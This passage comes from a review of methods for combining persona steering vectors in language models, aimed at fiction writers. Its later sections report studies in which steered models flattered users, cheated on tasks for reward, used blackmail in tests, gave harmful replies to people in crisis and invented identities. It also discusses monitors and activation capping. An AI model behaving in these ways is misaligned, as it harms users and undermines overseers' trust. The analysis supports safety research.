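*ORBIT* reports angles that show how plain addition can go wrong. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone have a cosine of -0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone have a cosine of 0.46. Adding two vectors of length 1 gives a push towards each trait of 1 plus the cosine. Concise and expert partly cancel, so the push towards each is only 0.55. Casual and empathetic reinforce each other, so the push towards each is 1.46. A coefficient that suits one pair will therefore be far too weak or too strong for the other. Raising the coefficient to 1.8 would restore the full push towards concise and expert, but the composite would then be 1.9 times as long as a single vector.

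ORBIT rotates activations instead of adding vectors to them. For each trait, it takes the usual difference of means and a second direction, along which individual pairs of examples vary most after the first is removed. It then combines all the traits' directions into one subspace, which has up to four dimensions for two traits.

At each new token, the code splits the activation into a part inside this subspace and a remainder, which it leaves alone. It also computes the activation's projection on each trait's direction. A trait with a positive projection counts as present and gets no weight, while a trait with a negative projection gets a weight equal to the size of that projection. The weighted sum of the directions, scaled to length 1, is the target:

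new inside part = length of the old inside part × target direction

The rotation doesn't change the activation's length, so the code can repeat it at every layer without the build-up that repeated additions would cause. An optional "boost" then adds a small vector towards each trait that the token's activation points away from. The user tunes the boost's size for each combination of traits.

The rule can remove a trait that a token already has. Suppose suspense and lyricism are at right angles, and the inside part of a token's activation is 3 along suspense and -1 along lyricism. Only lyricism is negative, so the target points purely along lyricism. The rotation keeps the inside part's length of √10, so it changes (3, -1) to about (0, 3.2), which adds lyricism but removes all the suspense. The damage may be limited, because ORBIT rotates only the normalised copy that each attention block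 or small network reads, and the residual stream still holds the suspense.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored each attribute from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain over unsteered text across the three models, calculated from the published scores.

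| Attributes steered together | Tones, plain addition | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, plain addition | Traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.51 | 1.22 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

As the number of combined traits rises to three, ORBIT keeps most of its effect, while plain addition loses almost four fifths of its own. With tones, both methods lose about four fifths of their effect, and ORBIT ends up only 0.06 points ahead. Even with two tones, ORBIT improved only 53 to 67 per cent of the targeted tones, compared with 47 to 56 per cent for plain addition.

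This is the opposite of what we would expect if ORBIT worked by removing interference. Most of the trait vectors have small cosines with one another, so there was little overlap to remove, while the tones include the clashing and overlapping pairs that motivated the method. ORBIT also beats plain addition on a single trait, where there is no second vector to interfere. Ghasemi and colleagues themselves think ORBIT succeeds with resistant traits such as evil and deception because it steers at every layer.

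The boost, which is a form of addition, supplies more than half of ORBIT's gain on pairs of traits. On Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered text scores about 1.7, rotation alone raises this to 2.43, and the standard boost raises it to 3.51. Doubling the boost raises the score to 4.12 but cuts coherence from 82.2 to 56.6. Plain addition never scored above 2.16 in the same series of tests, so ORBIT's lead on traits looks real even if its cause is uncertain.

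The concise and expert pair, with a cosine of -0.45, is a more direct test. ORBIT raised concise from 5.75 to 6.38 and expert from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging two separate rotations, with no shared subspace, gave 6.13 and 7.69. The scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 answers per method. If so, ORBIT's lead is a total of four points across 32 ratings. Ghasemi and colleagues say that the simpler rotations do not consistently improve both attributes, but averaging improved both for this pair.

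ORBIT worked much better when used to raise one tone and suppress another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4, while coherence dropped from 94.7 to 84.4. But a casual answer rarely sounds expert, so raising the first tone largely amounts to suppressing the second.

### Setting a trait to a chosen level

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, start with the coefficient, because the same value can have very different effects with different vectors. For each trait, they look for a range of coefficients that includes zero and over which the trait score climbs steeply from near its lowest value to near its highest. They then rescale that range to run from -1 to 1. For a power-seeking vector, the useful range was about -0.6 to 0.5, and the score fell beyond 0.5. Limiting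 coefficients in this way might fix any of Zeng and colleagues' failed pairs that were steered too strongly.

Their second change is to set the strength of a trait where plain steering pushes it:

new activation = old activation + (target − current projection) × *u*

Here *u* is the trait's vector scaled to length 1. A level of 1 puts the target at the average for text with the trait, and a level of -1 puts it at the average for text without it.

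Suppose ordinary text averages 2 along the suspense direction and suspenseful text averages 12, so the suspense vector has a length of 10. Adding it moves a token at 3 to 13 and a token at 11 to 21, far above the average for suspenseful text. Setting the level to 1, which corresponds to that average, moves both tokens to 12. This prevents overshooting, but it also erases the difference in suspense between the two tokens at that layer. A suspenseful story needs calm passages as well as tense ones. Ogasawara and colleagues did not test stories, so it is unclear whether a fixed level would reduce that contrast.

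When two vectors overlap, setting the second trait shifts the first. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore describe the relevant part of the activation by how much of each vector it contains:

relevant part = *z*₁*u*₁ + *z*₂*u*₂

The code sets *z*₁ and *z*₂ to the chosen values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Unlike in the simple orthogonalisation described earlier, the order of the vectors doesn't matter, and neither vector loses the part it shares with the other.

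But changing one trait's coordinate also moves the activation along the other trait's vector, unless the two vectors are orthogonal. The activation's projection on the first vector is *z*₁ + *rz*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the coordinates and *r* is the cosine between the vectors. The vectors for power and for coordinating with other AI systems have a cosine of 0.87, so changing the coordination coordinate moves the activation along the power direction by 87 per cent of that change.

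The same algebra shows that this step cannot improve plain addition. Adding an amount *c* to *z*₁ and converting back adds exactly *cu*₁, just as plain addition does. Changing the coordinates can help only when the code sets a level rather than adding to it.

Most of the tests used Llama 2 7B Chat and questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. The score is how much more the model favours that answer. Across ten pairings of highly correlated traits, varying one trait changed the other's score with an average standard deviation of 1.51 under plain addition and 0.83 under the combined method. When the code set the traits in turn without changing coordinates, the figure was 0.98 for the trait it set first and 0.36 for the trait it set last. This fits the algebra, in which only the last trait gets exactly the projection the user asked for.

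The combined method also roughly doubled the range over which a user could vary a trait, from 1.55 to 3.22 with the second trait at -1 and from 1.79 to 3.51 with it at 1. Most of the increase came from setting the levels, which gave ranges of 3.22 and 3.04 without the change of coordinates.

These gains shrank when the model wrote its own answers. GPT-5-mini scored the written answers from 0 to 10 for six of the pairings, and the range rose only from 1.95 to 2.24 and from 2.79 to 3.29. Setting the levels without changing coordinates had done so well on the two-option questions, but it gave almost no control over written answers, with ranges of 0.09 and 0.16. Success on two-option questions is evidently a poor predictor of control over written text. One trait overwriting another can't explain so large a loss, because setting the second trait multiplies the first trait's range by 1 − *r*²,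 where *r* is the cosine. Even at a cosine of 0.87, the first trait should keep about a quarter of its range.

On Qwen3-8B, again with two-option questions, the combined method did better than plain addition when the second trait was set to -1 (0.69 vs. 0.54) but worse when it was set to 1 (0.38 vs. 0.62).

### Warm but not sycophantic

Ogasawara and colleagues chose warmth and sycophancy as their main example because a model acting as a therapist should be kind without agreeing to everything. A novelist might want the same combination in a blunt but loving grandmother. Each score is the percentage of two-option questions on which the model favoured the answer that showed the trait.

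| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised and set to a level | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The new methods recover some of the warmth, but the model still ends up much colder than it was without steering. The 12-point gain from orthogonalised addition is puzzling, because by the published formulas that method should be identical to plain addition. The two runs may have used different amounts of steering.

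When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their examples along the warmth and sycophancy directions, the region for warm, non-sycophantic text was nearly empty, even after orthogonalisation, which may explain why that combination is so hard to reach. They think some examples meant to show only one trait show both. The warmth vector may also partly encode length, since the warmest version of an answer was longer than the coldest in 79.5 per cent of cases.

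Better examples might therefore help more than a better way of combining vectors. For the grandmother, one could collect text in which someone disagrees kindly and extract a single vector from it instead of combining two, but the writer would then lose separate control of the two traits.

### Giving each vector its own layer

In 2024, Teun van der Weij, Massimo Poesio and Nandi Schoots tried merging several vectors by injecting their sum. According to Kang and colleagues, this was largely unsuccessful because the behaviours interfered. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues later combined two instructions by injecting vectors at different layers, though they tested one model on a small set of prompts. Merging may not explain the different results, because van der Weij and colleagues steered abstract concepts related to safety, while Stolfo and colleagues steered instructions about the form of an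 answer, which may be easier to combine.

Kang and colleagues argue that plain addition works reliably once each attribute has its own layer and strength. They tested this with language and conciseness in two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, they injected the language vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a coefficient of 6.

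They scored each answer to 70 English prompts on whether it was in the right language, how much shorter it was than the unsteered answer, and whether it was relevant and coherent. They combined the three scores using a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low.

The results for this pair do not support the word "reliably". On average, steering generally did worse than a prompt asking for a brief answer in the chosen language, and success varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B did best.

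One of the published successes also shows that the measures are easy to satisfy. The steered Llama-3.1-8B was asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. It wrote that vaccines protect against infection, so there is no illness and no pain. The answer is short and in German, but it has several grammatical errors and doesn't mention herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues attribute the uneven results to a slight overlap between the two vectors at late layers. This explanation is not very convincing, because they injected both vectors in the first half of each model, where their cosine similarity was close to zero. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens, which suggests that it may partly reflect text length.

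Testing whether it helps to add vectors at separate layers would take the same-layer control suggested earlier, not a comparison between steering and prompting. In the comparison by Subbiah and colleagues, adding vectors at separate layers produced some of the least coherent text. Their coefficients may have been too high, but the result is still a reason not to expect much from separate layers alone.

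### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues think steering harms coherence because the residual stream carries so much besides the persona. An attention block has many heads, and each adds its own output to the stream, so they looked for the heads that supply the persona. They computed a persona vector for each head and measured how much it contributed to the persona vector of the whole block.

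Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads that stood out for all six personas they tested, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and called them "style modulation heads". When they switched off the main contributing heads in Qwen while prompting it for a persona, the trait score fell sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Switching off random heads did not have this effect on the trait score.

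They then added the persona vectors only at these heads and compared this with steering at other places, using the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 17.8 with the usual steering of the residual stream and 60.7 with the three heads. Across tests of both adding and suppressing traits, steering at the heads did best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

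This is the largest improvement in the trade-off between trait and coherence among the methods here, and it could leave more room to add a second vector before coherence suffers. But the main experiments steer one persona at a time. The method uses the same three heads for every persona, so vectors for humour and melancholy would have to share them, which could worsen the interference between the two. Anyone combining personas this way should test for that first.

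The method may also be harder to apply to other models. In gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers, so a user would have to search more layers and balance more injections.

### Changing the weights to suit the situation

A character doesn't need every trait at full strength in every scene, so *PERSONA* chooses new coefficients before each reply, based on the character's description and the latest message.

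The code still combines the vectors by plain addition, so any two that interfere will still interfere whenever both are active. The method can avoid using both when the scene needs only one. It needs an extra run of the model for every reply. The win rates reported earlier don't show whether changing the weights works better than keeping them fixed. A story written as a single reply would get only one set of weights, so a writer would have to generate it scene by scene to benefit.

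In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt the steering to the topic of the question. They work with neurons, the individual units inside a layer's small network, instead of persona vectors. They had the model answer questions on 30 topics under opposite personality prompts and recorded, for each topic, which neurons became active more often under one prompt than the other.

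For each new question, the IRIS method compares the model's activity under the two prompts with the stored record for each topic. It then strengthens the neurons for the trait, giving the most weight to the most similar topics, and can switch off neurons for the opposite trait. A humorous remark at a funeral could therefore use different neurons from one at a party.

On PersonalityBench, IRIS averaged 9.59 out of 10 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, an earlier method that steers neurons without regard to topic. The whole lead comes from openness, where IRIS scored 9.63 and NPTI scored 8.50. IRIS scored lower than NPTI on agreeableness and conscientiousness and almost the same on the other two traits. On a second benchmark that Wei and colleagues built around the 30 topics, IRIS averaged 9.26 and NPTI 9.09, and IRIS scored higher on all five traits. These results suggest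 that the situation matters a little, but both benchmarks score each trait separately and don't test combinations.

### Learning how to combine traits

Other methods learn the combination from examples. K-Steering trains a small neural network to recognise all the chosen attributes in the activations. At each token, it moves the activations in the direction that most increases the network's scores for the attributes the user wants. MAT-STEER trains a vector for each attribute and a gate that sets the vector's strength at each token. It also penalises overlap between vectors. MSRS learns one subspace for what the attributes share and others for what is specific to each. The steering-token method mentioned earlier trains special input tokens instead of editing the activations directly.

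K-Steering can use the same contrasting answers as ordinary vectors, but the user must retrain its network whenever the set of attributes changes. MAT-STEER needs more data. For one comparison, Ghasemi and colleagues trained it on 500 positive and 500 negative examples per attribute. This would be a serious burden for a writer who wants to try a new trait in every chapter.

In *ORBIT*'s tests, the extra training brought little benefit. For pairs of traits on Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-STEER scored 1.51 out of 10, compared with 1.42 for unsteered text, 2.04 for plain addition and 3.08 for ORBIT. K-Steering often scored about the same as unsteered text. However, these results for rival methods come from a paper that proposes its own. K-Steering left Qwen's scores on single tones unchanged at 4.10, which looks more like the result of a setting that was too weak than of a method that can't work.

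Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to compare their method with MAT-STEER on truthfulness, toxicity and bias, but could not reproduce the original conditions. Their unsteered model scored 89.0 on the toxicity test, compared with 48.1 in the MAT-STEER study, so the two studies' gains cannot be compared. In their own runs, setting all three traits without orthogonalising them gave the best score on every test. Orthogonalisation lowered truthfulness from 84.0 to 78.5 and the other two scores slightly.

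### What each method needs

None of the tests above evaluates stories. The closest evidence on fiction is Vechtomova and colleagues' study of strange literary passages, which injected two vectors at neighbouring layers. It shows that vectors at separate layers can work together in short prose, but not that separating them helped. The table's entries for creative text cover only the studies discussed here.

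| Method | Data needed | Settings to tune | Evidence on creative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in a shared subspace (*ORBIT*) | Contrasting pairs for each trait, up to 150 per tone | Size of the boost for each combination | No separate score; one of 20 prompt categories for traits is creative or hypothetical |
| Setting levels in separate coordinates (Ogasawara and colleagues) | Two-option questions for each trait | Layer, useful range and level of each trait | Never tested |
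| Separate layers (Kang and colleagues) | Contrasting prompts or sentences for each attribute | Layer and coefficient for each attribute | Never tested by Kang and colleagues; Vechtomova and colleagues used neighbouring layers for literary passages |
| Selected attention heads (Izawa and colleagues) | About 200 answers per persona | Choice of heads and coefficient | Never tested on stories; humour tested on general questions |
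| Weights that change with each reply (*PERSONA*) | The usual contrasting answers, plus a character description | Layer and cutoff for small adjustments; the model picks the weights | Dialogue in character, but no stories |
| Neurons chosen by topic (Wei and colleagues) | Answers on 30 topics under opposite prompts | Overall strength and a cutoff for switching neurons off | Never tested |
| Learned combinations | Contrasting or labelled examples and a training run | Training settings and steering strength | None in the comparisons by Ghasemi and colleagues or Ogasawara and colleagues |

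## What risks does combining personas raise for control of a model's character?

Better ways of combining vectors can make a persona stronger or cleaner, but they don't confine it to the story. A vector added at every token affects the villain's lines, the narrator's description and any advice the model gives the user afterwards. A writer who wants to depict a cruel character may therefore also get cruel advice from the model.

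There is good evidence that a single vector can change how a model behaves outside fiction, but much less evidence about combinations. One study combined several harmful traits and found that the model responded badly to people in distress, but nobody has shown that personas that are harmless alone become harmful together.

### Depicting a character and changing the speaker

Suppose an author is writing about a surgeon who is both charming and cruel, and steers the model by adding a vector for each trait at every token. In the story, the surgeon compliments a frightened patient on her coat, then remarks that nobody has come to visit her. The narrator also sounds a little contemptuous, which the author may not mind. The author then asks the model whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache while on warfarin, a blood thinner. An unsteered model should warn her that the two together can cause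 serious bleeding and suggest asking a pharmacist. With both vectors still active, the model might instead call her clever and tell her not to worry about one tablet.

The vectors might do less damage than this. If they changed only the tone, the model would still give the right warning, but rudely. A prompt could avoid the problem by telling the model to limit the cruelty to the surgeon's dialogue, but a vector includes no such instruction. The vector's effect still depends on the context, because later layers combine it with everything else in the residual stream.

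In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents who is speaking. They compared the model answering as itself, playing a persona such as a janitor or a dog, and writing a story about a character. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to split the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable idea. They then steered the model with one feature at a time.

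Depending on the layer, between 94 and 100 per cent of the features for tone, such as formal, childlike or gritty, changed how the model spoke as itself as well as how it wrote fiction. This is partly because of how tone features were defined. A feature had to work in at least four of six test groups, and only four of the groups involved role-play or stories, so a feature that didn't affect the model's own speech counted only if it worked in all four of those.

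At the latest layer tested, 29 per cent of the features for a subject, such as machinery or teaching, had no consistent effect on the model speaking as itself. Features for the assistant's habits, such as offering help, changed the personas the model played, but only one of them also changed the characters in its stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model keeps much of the default assistant when it plays a persona but not when it writes a character. A vector extracted from stories might therefore affect the assistant less than one extracted from role-play.

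In one experiment, vectors extracted from stories about fictional characters changed a commercial model's own stated preferences. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion. They then asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, and added an emotion vector to the words describing some of the activities. The "hostile" vector lowered an activity's rating by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and the "blissful" vector raised it by 212. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 15 per cent with the hostile vector and 77 per cent with the blissful one.

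These vectors came from characters in stories, yet they changed the choices the model made as itself. Because they were added while the model processed the descriptions of the activities, they may have changed what the activities seemed to involve rather than the model's own disposition. But Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks to earn a reward and used blackmail in tests. They found that the model's own emotion signals follow the current text and don't persist as a mood, whereas steering at every token keeps the signal constant.

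### What happens to factual answers

The tests in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) come closest to the author's question about ibuprofen. The researchers steered four models towards single emotions and Big Five traits, using prompts, fine-tuning or vectors, and tried more than 15,000 configurations. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TrustLLM, which measures truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

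The comparison included only methods that scored at least 4 out of 5 for fluency, to exclude broken text. One of the better vector settings, at two middle layers, produced the intended emotion in 74.6 per cent of open-ended answers. Fluency fell from 5.0 without steering to 4.3, and coherence fell from 4.7 to 3.8. A prompt with examples reached 87.3 per cent, and its text was slightly more fluent and coherent than the steered text.

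Steering towards joy or anger made the model less likely to correct a false statement in a question. Anger also produced more abusive language, although it made the model more careful with private information. Joy increased several measures of bias, and a vector for agreeableness made the model agree with more stereotypes. Steering towards a pleasant emotion with either a vector or a prompt could also weaken refusals.

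Two of the published answers show that a model given a persona can get facts wrong. When a question wrongly credited Google to the founders of Apple, the angry model identified the mistake but misnamed one of Google's founders as "Larry Mullen" and called the other an idiot. Asked about the first smartphone, the joyful model named a "Motorola DynaMichie", which appears to be made up.

How often this happens is less certain, because the grading was sometimes wrong on emotional prose. In one case, the joyful model's answer identified a misconception about the Berlin Wall, but the judge marked it wrong because most of it celebrated the fall of the Wall. Automatic scoring also failed when the model added comments to a yes-or-no answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that such errors explain some of the low scores.

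These results come from single vectors, and the traits differ from the surgeon's. Still, the findings for joy and agreeableness suggest that the charm vector could be as much of a problem as the cruelty vector. An author would expect trouble from cruelty but might not think to check charm.

A persona set by a prompt seems less likely to change what a model treats as true than one instilled by deep training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models played people from past eras and defended beliefs of the time that are now known to be false. When challenged, prompted models often withdrew the belief while staying in character. Even models with ordinary fine-tuning on a persona defended such beliefs only 14 per cent of the time. After much deeper character training, Llama 3.3 70B defended them 62 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 8B 42 per cent. Running the same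 challenge on a model steered with persona vectors would show whether the vectors act more like a prompt or more like deep training.

### When the combined traits are themselves harmful

The most direct evidence on combinations comes from *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, by Xin Wei Chia, Swee Liang Wong and Jonathan Pan. They built harmful personas to study conversations in which a chatbot makes a distressed person feel worse. Each persona combined up to eight traits, such as playing down distress, encouraging distrust of others and offering sympathy without guidance.

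The researchers tested three open-weight models on messages from people in crisis and people who were not. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5. For a message about suicide, a 3 means the reply shows some care but omits key safety steps, and a 1 means it is harmful. The table gives the average scores for 20-turn conversations, followed by coherence from 0 to 100. For each model, the researchers chose one combination to preserve coherence and another to strengthen the traits.

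| Model | Unsteered | Combination chosen for coherence | Combination chosen for strong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.7 / 92.9 | 2.6 / 81.1 | 1.8 / 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 / 95.0 | 3.0 / 92.0 | 2.3 / 83.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.6 / 98.0 | 2.4 / 78.1 | 1.8 / 62.7 |

Some of the lowest scores may reflect incoherent text, especially from the smallest model. The result is clearest for Llama, whose replies became 1.1 points worse while coherence fell by only 3 points, so the steering changed the content of the replies and not just the quality of the writing. The damage was also greater over 20 turns than in single replies, where the same combination lowered Llama's score from 4.3 to 3.8, possibly because the model imitates its own earlier replies.

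Chia and colleagues describe these results as harmful outcomes, but no person took part in the conversations. They made each conversation by splitting one real message into sentences and giving the model one sentence at a time, so the user never reacted to anything the model wrote. The model did give harmful replies, and it is reasonable to infer that these would harm users, but the study did not measure that harm.

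A standard safety test did not detect the problem. Chia and colleagues also gave the models 520 openly harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Unsteered Llama produced unsafe content for about 28 of them, compared with four and one, respectively, under the combinations from the table. The researchers take this as a sign that the steering left the model's general safety training intact. The result also shows how little such a test covers, because a user who confides in a chatbot makes no forbidden request for it to refuse.

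With the stronger combination, Llama's scores rose most for romanticising loss and attachment (from 4 to 64 out of 100) and for sympathy without guidance (from 15 to 61). Its score for failing to respond properly to a crisis, which includes dismissing the user's concerns, reached only 7. A person talking to this model might therefore find it affectionate rather than cold.

Every trait in the combination was harmful on its own, and the main results compare the combination only with the unsteered model. They show that a model with several harmful traits gives bad advice, but not that combining the traits did more harm than the worst one would have alone, or that a harmless pair such as melancholy and wit could have a similar effect. Researchers could test such a pair by measuring its interaction, as defined earlier, on the same messages.

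### Drifting away from the assistant

Combining harmless personas could still cause trouble if they all push the model in the same unwanted direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identified a candidate for such a direction. They asked three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles and to answer normally. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for normal answers, which gave a vector that points towards the helpful assistant each model plays by default.

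Many of the roles and traits that a fiction writer might want lie at the other end. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were among the roles least like the assistant, and in Qwen 3 32B the traits furthest from it included dramatic, enigmatic and subversive. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to act as a software debugger, it gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. Without steering, it said it was a language model. Steering further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. A novelist might like that prose but would not want advice based on an invented career.

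A model far from the assistant persona was also somewhat more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers had models play each role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between a model's position in the first turn and its rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. The instruction to play a demon could affect both position and behaviour, so the correlation doesn't prove that moving away from the assistant causes harmful answers. Steering provides better evidence of a causal link. On prompts designed to bring out harmful personas, steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, while steering away increased them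 slightly.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed within the assistant's usual range when users asked for help with writing or code, but drifted from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. Requests to write in a particular voice also caused drift, unlike requests to edit a draft.

The drift seemed to depend mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position. In one conversation, Qwen started out playing a broker who traded on inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back into the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. A factual question may therefore help a prompted model drop a character, whereas a vector keeps pushing with the same force whatever the user asks.

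Combining personas could make it harder to foresee how strongly they push the model away from the assistant. Suppose four persona vectors of length 1 are at right angles to one another, and each has a cosine of -0.3 with the Assistant Axis. Their sum has a length of 2 and a projection on the axis of 4 × -0.3 = -1.2, so its cosine with the axis is -1.2 / 2 = -0.6. The cosine doubles because the part the personas share adds up in full, while the parts that make each one distinctive point in different directions. Even if the user scales the sum back to length 1, it pushes the model away from the assistant twice as hard as any one of the vectors. This is a calculation about activations, and whether real literary vectors behave this way in text remains untested.

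### Dark fiction and the risks of prompts

Fiction needs cruel characters, and wanting to write one doesn't imply bad intent. Prompted models often portray them poorly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points when the performance contradicted the character's profile. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with plain aggression. This would ruin a character like the surgeon, who needs to be charming.

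The average difference between paragons and villains was only 0.59 points, about what the scoring formula deducts for one extra inconsistency of the mildest kind (0.5 or 0.6 points). Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, but this is uncertain because the models they compared also differ in many other ways. Still, a writer whose villains keep turning into bullies has a legitimate reason to try a vector. Earlier results showed that the traits models are trained to avoid are often among the easiest to add by steering. This makes vectors useful for such characters and also easy to misuse.

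Prompted characters do not always hold back either. *ANIMASK* (2026) replayed simulated stories and compared what a character did at each decision with what the model would do without the persona. Where the two differed, the model without the persona was more cautious. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did so at about four in five decision points, across five models. A character's interview score did not predict how much its persona changed its choices. A convincing voice is therefore a poor guide to how a prompted character will behave, and the same may be true of steered characters.

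Prompts can also produce harm outside a story. In tests by Lu and colleagues, prompts that told models to adopt a persona willing to comply led to harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the same kind of question was asked alone. Restricting vectors would not reduce this risk. The fairest way to judge a vector's extra risk would be to compare it with a prompt that produces an equally convincing villain, asking the model the same questions under each condition after the story ends.

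### Who can add a vector

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so anyone who can run an open-weight model can do it. Hobbyists have published ready-made collections of vectors, which save others the work of extracting them. Users of a closed commercial chatbot generally can't add vectors, but the company that runs it can, as Anthropic's experiments on Claude show.

A company could also offer a writing service based on an open-weight model and steer it without telling its customers. The vector, like a hidden system prompt, would not appear in the conversation, so if the model became flattering, customers would have little way of knowing why. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend that services disclose such steering, log its settings and restrict it where vulnerable people are likely to use the system.

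Technical safeguards mainly protect people who want them, such as an author or an honest company trying to prevent accidents. Someone who controls the model and intends to cause harm can remove a limit or switch off a monitor.

### Safeguards for combined personas

Because unwanted effects can add up or interact, a safe result for each vector separately doesn't guarantee a safe combination. The exact combination needs its own tests, at the strength the writer will use. Banayeeanzade and colleagues advise repeating safety tests after any change in steering. The tests should include factual questions with false premises, requests for practical advice and messages from people in distress, because the AdvBench results show that a refusal benchmark is not enough. Each test should be run with and without a story earlier in the conversation.

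A limit on strength should apply to the sum of the added vectors, because several vectors can each stay below the limit and still exceed it together. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest caps and low default strengths. Tuning the coefficients for coherence offers little protection, and fluent text may make bad advice more persuasive. Llama gave much worse replies to people in crisis at a coherence score of 92, well above the threshold of 75 that Subbiah and colleagues used.

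The model's activations could also provide a warning, and Anthropic proposes using persona vectors to monitor them for changes in a model's character during use. For the surgeon, a high projection on cruelty would be uninformative, because the code has just added cruelty to the activations. A monitor would have to track traits the author didn't ask for, such as a tendency to invent facts, and measure them at layers after the injection. It would also have to distinguish the story's tokens from the rest, or it would raise an alarm whenever a villain spoke. A low projection can't rule out a change in behaviour either, since Bhandari and colleagues found large side effects between vectors that were exactly orthogonal.

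Lu and colleagues went further and used the measurement to correct the model. If the projection of an activation *h* on the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen minimum τ, their "activation capping" adds just enough of the axis to restore it:

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the code adds 1.5*v*. If the projection is above 2, the code changes nothing. With the best settings, this adjustment reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence.

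About four in ten of the harmful answers remained, and the researchers chose the settings partly for their results on these prompts, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks tested fiction. Capping keeps assistant-like activation above a minimum, which could weaken the portrayal of a ghost or a trickster because those characters lie in the direction it blocks. Applying the cap only to replies outside the story would avoid this conflict. Another option is to subtract the vector for an unwanted trait, though Anthropic reported that this reduced the model's capability.

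Prompts alone seem too weak to undo a harmful combination. Chia and colleagues searched for protective instructions, and the best one raised steered Llama's average score from 2.43 to 2.88. With three general safety prompts, the steered model scored between 2.38 and 2.66. Unsteered Llama had averaged 4.1 in the main test, so even the best prompt recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

The simplest safeguard is to stop steering when the story ends. An author could turn the vectors on for a scene and off before asking about medicine, which would be more reliable than relying on the model to detect where the fiction ends. But setting the coefficients to zero may not remove every trace, because models usually reuse stored calculations for earlier tokens, and those stored for the story still contain the effects of the vectors. To remove those effects, the program would have to process the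 conversation again without steering. Even then, the model could imitate the surgeon's manner from the text.

The author can avoid both problems by asking about ibuprofen in a new conversation with an unsteered model, without the cruel surgeon persona. The model might still slip into role-play, since Danilov and colleagues found that a feature linked to immersive role-play also became active in 4.3 per cent of Gemma's ordinary conversations, and in up to 23 per cent when the user expressed stress. In some of these, the model began to write stage directions.
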